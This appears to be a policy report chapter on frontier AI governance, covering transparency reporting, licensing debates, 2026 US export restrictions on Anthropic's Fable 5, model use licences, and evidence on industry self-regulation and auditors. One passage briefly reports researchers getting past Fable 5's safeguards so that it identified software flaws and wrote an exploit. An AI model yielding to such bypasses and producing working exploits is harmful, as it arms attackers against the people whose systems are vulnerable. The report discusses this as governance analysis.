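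The original framework had 39 questions in seven sections, on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, content marking, safety research and benefits to society. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first cycle by reading every submission, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of the framework's designers and users. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had answered, including 18 large companies. Nine of the 24 were Japanese and seven were American.

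Bogen and colleagues' list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, which had all signed the Seoul commitments, are not on it.

The answers were hard to compare. Microsoft's ran to 60 pages and Anthropic's to ten. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of AI. Several marked questions as not applicable. The answers varied this much because the questions were open and had no page limit, which Bogen and colleagues found let very different organisations take part. But a bank that wanted to know whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's would mostly find descriptions of how each company looks for risks.

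The OECD's own summary of 20 of the reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was more favourable. It found that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools, though few organisations had adopted them. Consumer-facing companies published system cards, while suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Some participants said that filling in the form had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together, which is a real benefit, but one for the companies themselves.

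Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate answers or acting inconsistently with them, but someone else would probably have to find the problem first.

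A simplified second version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, followed in May 2026. By then, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the framework, according to the OECD (2026). Wider participation will make the exercise more representative but will not solve the problem of checking the answers.

### Security and trade secrets

A detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help people misuse it. If a developer publishes the prompts that got past its nerve agent filter, someone will try them on the next model. Test reports can also reveal to rivals the training methods that a company spent heavily to develop.

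Lawmakers have largely accepted this objection. California's legislature found that incident reports and internal risk assessments could threaten public safety if they became public, and it exempted them from the state's public records law. New York did the same. Both states let developers black out parts of the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

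A company can give sensitive details to a regulator or auditor and publish only a summary. The European Code takes roughly this approach, giving the AI Office the full Model Report and the public at most a shortened one. In Illinois, the auditor will be entitled to the unredacted documents. Agencies in California and New York receive confidential reports on incidents and internal use, but neither state's law requires a developer to send its regulator the unredacted version of a framework or model report. In those states, the developer therefore makes the initial decision about what is a trade secret, and an official who doubted it would have to investigate.

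Sharing in confidence also has drawbacks. An agency that holds every leading developer's list of weaknesses is an attractive target for spies, so both states require the agency to restrict access to the reports on internal use. Other developers do not learn about weaknesses their own systems may share. A summary can also leave out the figure a reader needs. For example, "We found some uplift and applied safeguards" would describe both a test in which one more novice succeeded and a test in which 30 more did.

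Companies also worry that disclosing more than their rivals will make them look worse. Participants in the OECD framework strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that tests more thoroughly will find more problems. But if nobody may compare the reports, a company has less reason to write a good one. A standard set of questions about each model would reduce the problem, because a company could not look safer by skipping the awkward ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has said reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

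### When nobody can act on the report

Suppose the developer in the example publishes an honest report on 1 June, stating that the model gives novices substantial help with nerve agents, that its safeguards stop most but not all attempts, and that the company's framework permits the release. The developer has done what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back or gives an official the power to stop the launch. The attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish a report, making a false statement or breaking its own framework, but not for truthfully reporting that a model is dangerous.

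Even the duty to follow a framework depends on how the company has worded the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read 12 of these documents and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause in development. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

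The European Commission is better placed to act, at least in law, because it can require a provider to reduce a severe risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could therefore act on a Model Report that arrives shortly before launch, but the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to read the report in time and notice what the company has left out. Customers can also act by choosing another supplier, but most of the people a nerve agent would kill don't have that option.

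Supporters of California's law see disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the approach starts with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, without halting a valuable technology. New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without a new law. But the public will not learn which company had an incident, because the yearly reports, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, will give only anonymised and aggregated information. California's legislators may learn more, since the state's emergency office can send them individual reports.

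## Two meanings of licensing: permission from the state and terms of use

A call to "license AI responsibly" can mean state licensing or release licences. Under state licensing, a developer must wait for the government's permission, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. A release licence restricts how people use the model, through contract terms such as Meta's ban on using its Llama models for warfare, but does not limit what the developer can release.

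### What the 2023 proposals would have required

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime and wanted security guarantees before companies deployed their models.

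That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or AI for risky uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also have audited applicants. Congress did not enact the plan.

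In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would impose a burden out of proportion to the risk. They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. A deployment licence alone might not be enough, because a dangerous model could leak or be stolen before anyone applied to release it.

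A scheme that licenses both training and release might work as follows. The law sets a threshold, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in California's and New York's disclosure laws. A company planning a larger training run applies for permission and describes its security and the tests it will carry out. The authority agrees, on condition that the company guards the model's weights. When training ends, the company applies again with its test results, and the authority's own experts examine the model. If they find that it helps novices make a nerve agent, the authority can require a better filter, limit the model to vetted laboratories or refuse permission. After release, the company must report incidents, and the authority can revoke the licence if the filter fails. The two states' disclosure laws give officials no power to stop the release.

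### The argument and its weak points

The case for requiring permission needs five premises:

1. A future model could contribute to harm on a very large scale.
2. Some of that harm would be irreversible, or too costly for the company to pay for, so fines and lawsuits would come too late.
3. Competition gives companies a reason to release models whose risks fall mostly on other people.
4. A public authority can judge a model's danger before release better than a developer acting alone.
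5. The scheme would prevent more harm than it caused through delay, lost uses and reduced competition.

Governments and companies largely accepted the first premise at Seoul, and if it is true, the next two follow from ordinary economics. The premise about the authority's judgement is much more doubtful, because an authority, like a certifier, would have to work with unreliable tests and few independent experts. A supporter can reply that somebody has to decide using the same imperfect tests anyway, and at present it is a company with a financial interest in the answer. That is a good reply if the authority has staff comparable to the company's and full access to the model. An authority that only reads the company's paperwork would add little except delay.

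Critics also suspected the companies of asking for rules that would keep out competitors. A large developer can afford lawyers and security staff and can wait months for a license more easily than a start-up can, and officials who depend on its experts may come to see the risks as it does. Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. But once computing becomes cheap enough, small companies will reach the threshold too, so someone must keep revising it, and incumbents will lobby over each revision.

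Computing power is also a crude way to decide which models need a licence. Officials can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, but as methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same ability. A small model that specialises in biology could also be more dangerous than a huge one that translates novels. Officials could partly solve this in two steps, using computing power to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which need a licence, but they would still miss the small biology model.

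Open models are the hardest to license because nobody can recall copies of released weights. An authority that insists on being able to withdraw a model can therefore never license the release of its weights. Supporters of licensing would say this is why models must be checked before release. But a national authority can't stop a foreign company from publishing an equally capable model, and a ban would hurt the country's own researchers and small businesses. Licensing open models therefore makes most sense when a model is well ahead of anything available abroad, or when several governments apply similar rules.

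By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### What the US government did in 2026

Officials came closest to licensing in June 2026, after new models proved able to find and exploit software flaws. President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it over fears for American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar one on 2 June.

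Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, although they can decline to give the government early access. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a nerve agent.

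Officials had 60 days to work out the details. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate".

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either of two versions of a model it had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. After the release, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. A Bloomberg report carried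 by News Times (2026) adds that the department's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that every model the company had tested, including Kimi K2.7 and several of its own older models, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order removed little capability from the world. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which covers only one technique, not everything an attacker might have done with Fable.

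On 26 June the department let listed organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic published similar promises and also committed staff and computing power to joint research with the government.

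On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new flagship model to a few trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance, with OpenAI supplying names and officials giving feedback. According to the law firm Steptoe, about 20 organisations got access, the list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

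The table compares these measures with a licensing regime of the kind proposed in 2023.

| | Licensing regime | June order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory?** | Yes | No | Yes | No, according to OpenAI |
| **Trigger** | A threshold in the law | Classified hacking test | Report of a way past the safeguards | Government request |
| **Timing** | Before training or release | Before release | Three days after release | Before public release |
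| **Grounds for approval** | Published conditions | No approval needed | None stated in advance | None published |
| **Way to challenge a decision** | Appeal | No decision to appeal | Lawsuit | No published procedure |

The Fable order imposed a licence requirement on one company's exports, not on AI developers in general. Commerce ended the restriction by dropping the requirement, so there was no resulting licence that another company could use as a model. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the department which criteria it would use to grant a licence or restore access, and who would decide. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to.

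The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on powers over emerging technology and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such use. A person who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the answer as a release of the technology. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

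Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan. The worry is that officials could favour one company over another without having to give reasons. Officials could justify a short emergency order on the grounds that hacking tools can do damage within days while a statute takes years, but that doesn't explain why the criteria stayed secret afterwards.

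The companies drew different lessons. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* noted that in July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. All three companies then signed the September accord. Its steps do not include a government licence, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

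### How a release licence works

Developers can write a release licence without legislation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for adding *behavioural-use clauses*, which forbid particular uses, to software and model licences. Licences with these clauses are called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. They were meant to let developers turn unenforceable ethical guidelines into contract terms that a court can enforce.

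BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, has such a licence. Among other things, it forbids users to give medical advice with the model. A start-up that adapts BLOOM and sells the result to a clinic must include the same restrictions in its contract with the clinic. If the clinic then uses the adapted model to advise patients, it breaks that contract. The duty to pass on the restrictions also covers *distilled* models, which learn by imitating another model's output.

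Meta's Llama licence passes its terms on by requiring anyone who distributes a Llama model, or a model derived from one, to supply a copy of the agreement. The agreement includes a separate use policy, which forbids uses such as weapons development, malware and military work. It also has a purely commercial term, which requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence.

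If a user breaks the terms, Meta can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Meta could also sue for damages or for an order to stop. Several things make that difficult:

- The developer has to find out. People can run downloaded weights on their own machines, where the developer sees nothing.
- A contract binds only those who accept it. If the start-up leaves out the restrictions, the clinic may never have agreed to them.
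- Copyright could reach people who never agreed, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer generates.
- The developer may have lost nothing. The patient who got bad advice suffered the harm, and usually can't sue under a licence between other people.

A case about open-source software gives some reason to think AI licence terms can be enforced. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a programmer who gave code away could still use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions. But a person had written that code, and the conditions required users to give credit and mark their changes. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer was "medical advice".

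### How many models carry use clauses

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories under licences that restrict uses by the end of 2023. The best-known models included BLOOM, Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) on 12.1% of models and open-source licences, which do not restrict uses, on 61.5%.

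These figures show how often developers attach the clauses but don't measure whether users obey them. They also give a model that millions of people use the same weight as one that nobody has downloaded. Some of the growth may be automatic, since anyone who adapts Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to keep its restrictions.

The wording also varies because developers have added, dropped and rewritten clauses, so a company that combines models from three sources may have to follow three different sets of clauses. For this reason, McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses, with room for special ones in fields such as medicine.

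### When China's military researchers used Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into a military tool called ChatBIT. The tool was designed to gather and process intelligence. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

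The breach was unusually clear, because the researchers had described their work in a published paper. Even so, Meta could do little more than declare the licence at an end. It could not delete the researchers' copies, and a Chinese court was unlikely to help an American company stop military research. An army that kept such work secret would also avoid public embarrassment. A developer can also lift its own licence's ban on military use whenever it wants, and days after the report, Meta said that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

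A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce its terms of use much more effectively, because it can detect some misuse and stop serving the users responsible. OpenAI says that it reviews accounts flagged by its filters and looks for patterns across conversations. Anthropic disabled Fable for every user, which Meta could never do with Llama 2. This control is imperfect. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Anthropic also could not separate foreign users from Americans when the government told it to.

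### Fewer conditions on open models

There appears to be no public record of a court enforcing a behavioural-use clause against someone who misused an AI model. Responsible users may still obey the clauses, and a large company's lawyers will usually insist on it. The clauses therefore probably have the most effect on companies that worry about being sued, and the least on criminals and foreign armies.

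By 2025 several leading developers had released models without such clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* lists Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families whose open-source licences had none. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, forbade military use in the licence for its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache licence for its August 2025 open-weight models. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition, that very large commercial users display the model's name.

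Meta kept its use policy for Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had one for Gemma 3. Developers who drop use restrictions make their models easier for businesses to adopt, because businesses don't have to work out what a vague restriction means. Dropping the restrictions doesn't break the White House or Seoul pledges.

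## Theory and field experiments on promises and auditors

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually pays no fine, so whether it keeps the pledge depends on what else it stands to gain or lose. Researchers have studied this for decades in other industries, especially chemicals, where they can measure the harm.

### Reasons to keep a promise and reasons to break it

The most obvious reason to keep a promise is to protect one's reputation. A bank may avoid an AI developer that journalists have caught exaggerating its safety tests. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, so a developer that drops its safety promises may also lose the staff who cared about them.

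A company's reputation depends partly on its competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an industrial accident at one American chemical firm also harmed other firms. This spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the firms set up a body to regulate themselves. If the public would blame all AI developers for one developer's disaster, each has a reason to want the others to behave responsibly.

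Companies may also hope that a pledge will prevent a law or influence what goes into it. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe have used the threat of stricter rules to get firms to join voluntary programmes. This incentive disappears if companies stop believing the threat. It also gives them more reason to sign a pledge than to keep it, unless legislators can tell whether they keep it.

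But two more months of safety testing means two months without sales, during which a rival may launch first. A company can also profit from other companies' good behaviour without contributing to it. Nash, in a National Academies chapter on trade-association codes, points out that firms enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this *free riding* alongside *adverse selection*, in which careless firms sign up to look careful, and *moral hazard*, in which firms sign up and then skimp on the work.

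All three problems are worse when outsiders can't see what a firm does. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that this is true of AI companies. Even a developer's board and employees on other projects may not know whether the company is following its safety framework.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer can save $3 million by breaking a promise to test its model, but will lose $10 million in business if anyone finds out. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the promise costs it an average of $10*p* million. A company that cares only about money will therefore keep the promise if 10*p* is greater than 3, so detection must be more than 30% likely.

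Suppose a rival then skips its own tests and launches early. The developer will lose customers as well as time if it keeps its promise, so the saving from breaking it rises to, say, $6 million. The developer will then keep its promise only if detection is more than 60% likely. With a saving above $10 million, it would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught. The penalty might also shrink, because customers have less reason to punish one company for something its competitors do too.

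Suppose that the chance of detection is 40% and that both companies face the same figures.

| | Saving from breaking the promise | Average cost of breaking it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival keeps its promise** | $3 million | $4 million | Keep |
| **Rival breaks its promise** | $6 million | $4 million | Break |

Both companies keeping their promises is a stable outcome, and so is both breaking them, because in either case neither company would gain by changing course alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If a company thinks its rival will keep its word with probability *q*, its average saving from breaking its own is 3*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 6 − 3*q*. That is less than 4 only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. A company that would prefer for everyone to test may therefore skip its tests because it is only 60% confident that its rival will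 keep its word.

In this situation, it helps if companies can check on one another. Homewood and colleagues suggest that publishing the results of outside reviews would show developers that their competitors were taking precautions, which could reduce the pressure to release untested models. They add that some companies already define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

The example leaves out that a company can only guess at its chance of being caught, and that the penalty may come years later, after the company has profited from the model. Managers also do more than calculate. Some scholars think a shared code can change what managers consider normal, spread good methods and embarrass laggards without formal penalties.

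### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

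The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside checks, and in the programme's first decade it expelled no firm for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul pledge gives AI companies similar freedom.

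King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and 130 to 160 of these firms were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

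Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990 while members kept to about their earlier pace. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore wary of concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

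The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. That figure is accurate, but presenting it as a success for Responsible Care would have been misleading, and only the comparison with non-members shows why. The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have drawn public attention to the firms outside it and so pushed them to improve, a benefit that would make the programme look less effective in the comparison.

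King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making a firm with a poor record look much like the others and letting it say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. They also point out that the industry set out to protect its reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. This would fit Barnett and King's finding that accidents did less harm to other firms once the industry had organised itself, although the harm could also have fallen because members had become safer.

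There is some evidence that they had. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. Li, Khanna and Vidovic count it among the studies in which self-regulation improved firms' performance, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. An explosion destroys a firm's own equipment and is hard to hide, so firms may have had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes.

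### Adding outside certifiers

By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research that members now had a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 Responsible Care required outside certification.

This appears to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant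 effect. Neither result rules out a small benefit, particularly for serious accidents, which are too rare to compare easily.

Certification may have failed because a firm can have a well-run management system and still pollute. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies have the same limitation.

The record of other voluntary programmes is mixed. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe a disagreement over 33/50, a US Environmental Protection Agency scheme that invited companies to reduce their toxic releases. Research published in 1999 credited the scheme with significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. According to King's review in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, successful programmes face pressure from campaigners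 or the threat of regulation, and an impartial party checks whether members comply.

The American nuclear industry had both. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation had reduced competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

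### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside audits can also fail because of the auditors. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. On paper the rules were strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

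Even so, some plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board on an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They tested it for two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, assigning about half at random to the new system and leaving the rest under the old one.

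| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| **Back-checks** | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| **Bonus for accuracy** | None | In the second year |
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 5% |

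Under the old system, auditors mostly reported figures just below the legal limit. They reported particle levels in smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, they found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

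Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and the average reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme values.

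The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. In terms of the worked example, honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty large enough to change their behaviour.

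Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They also warn that the results might fade over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could pay into a central fund, and a public body could use it to pay auditors and assign them to developers. Illinois's law instead lets developers choose their own auditors, and Gujarat's experience shows that written rules can achieve little when clients make that choice.

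Back-checks might be easier for AI models than for factories, because a stored model doesn't change between inspections the way a chimney's smoke does. A second team could repeat the first team's tests on exactly the same version, as long as the developer kept it and gave them access.

Interpreting the results would be much harder for AI, because dangerous capability has no agreed unit or limit. The Gujarat auditors compared each reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and the back-checkers used the same methods. If two teams get different results from the same AI model, one may be dishonest or merely worse at prompting. A bonus for matching the back-check would reward both teams if they missed the same danger.

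It is easier to check whether a company did what it said it would. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this *compliance review* from an *adequacy review*, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. They suggest that a reviewer could turn a framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. Whether a company tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, for example, should have a yes-or-no answer. But a company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review, just as a chemical firm could meet the pollution code by using less office paper.

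The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An honest audit of a voluntary AI pledge makes a company more likely to be caught breaking it, but the only penalties are those that customers, staff and the public choose to impose. A trade association of AI developers could not easily add penalties, because American antitrust law often limits competitors' ability to punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

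Researchers would struggle to run a similar experiment in AI. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, and the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may never happen, even at a careless company. Studies like King and Lenox's would also be difficult, because California's and New York's summaries of AI incidents will be anonymous. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms only because the law made every large plant publish its emissions.

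## Scores based on what companies publish

AI developers have no equivalent of the chemical industry's public pollution register. Researchers who want to compare them have mostly had to score what the companies choose to publish.

### Thirty questions about eight promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signatories on how far they had kept their promises by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. For example, they used two indicators for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. The first was whether the company had set up a bounty, contest or prize for finding weaknesses in its AI. The second was whether any existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting software flaws, covered its AI systems.

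The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgments in all. For each judgment, they looked for documents that the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, blog posts and usage policies, and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each score depended on what the company chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A company got a point if its documents were good enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if they fell short or the search found none.

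Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who each gave points to just over half the cases at random would have agreed about half the time. About seven cases per company were disputed, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small gap between two companies' totals means little.

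OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points, or 13%. The average was 53%. (In the abstract of their conference version, Wang and colleagues give 54%, but the points add up to 256 out of 480, which is 53.3%.)

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned points on two indicators for sharing information about risks, which explains a little of the gap. Without those indicators, the averages are 73% and 42%. The members also include the developers with the most advanced models and the most staff to write about them,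 which may explain more of the gap than anything the forum did.

The results for each promise varied even more. In this table, the last row leaves out three points that one company received automatically.

| Promise | Indicators | Average | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Report on new models | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
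| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Apply AI to society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
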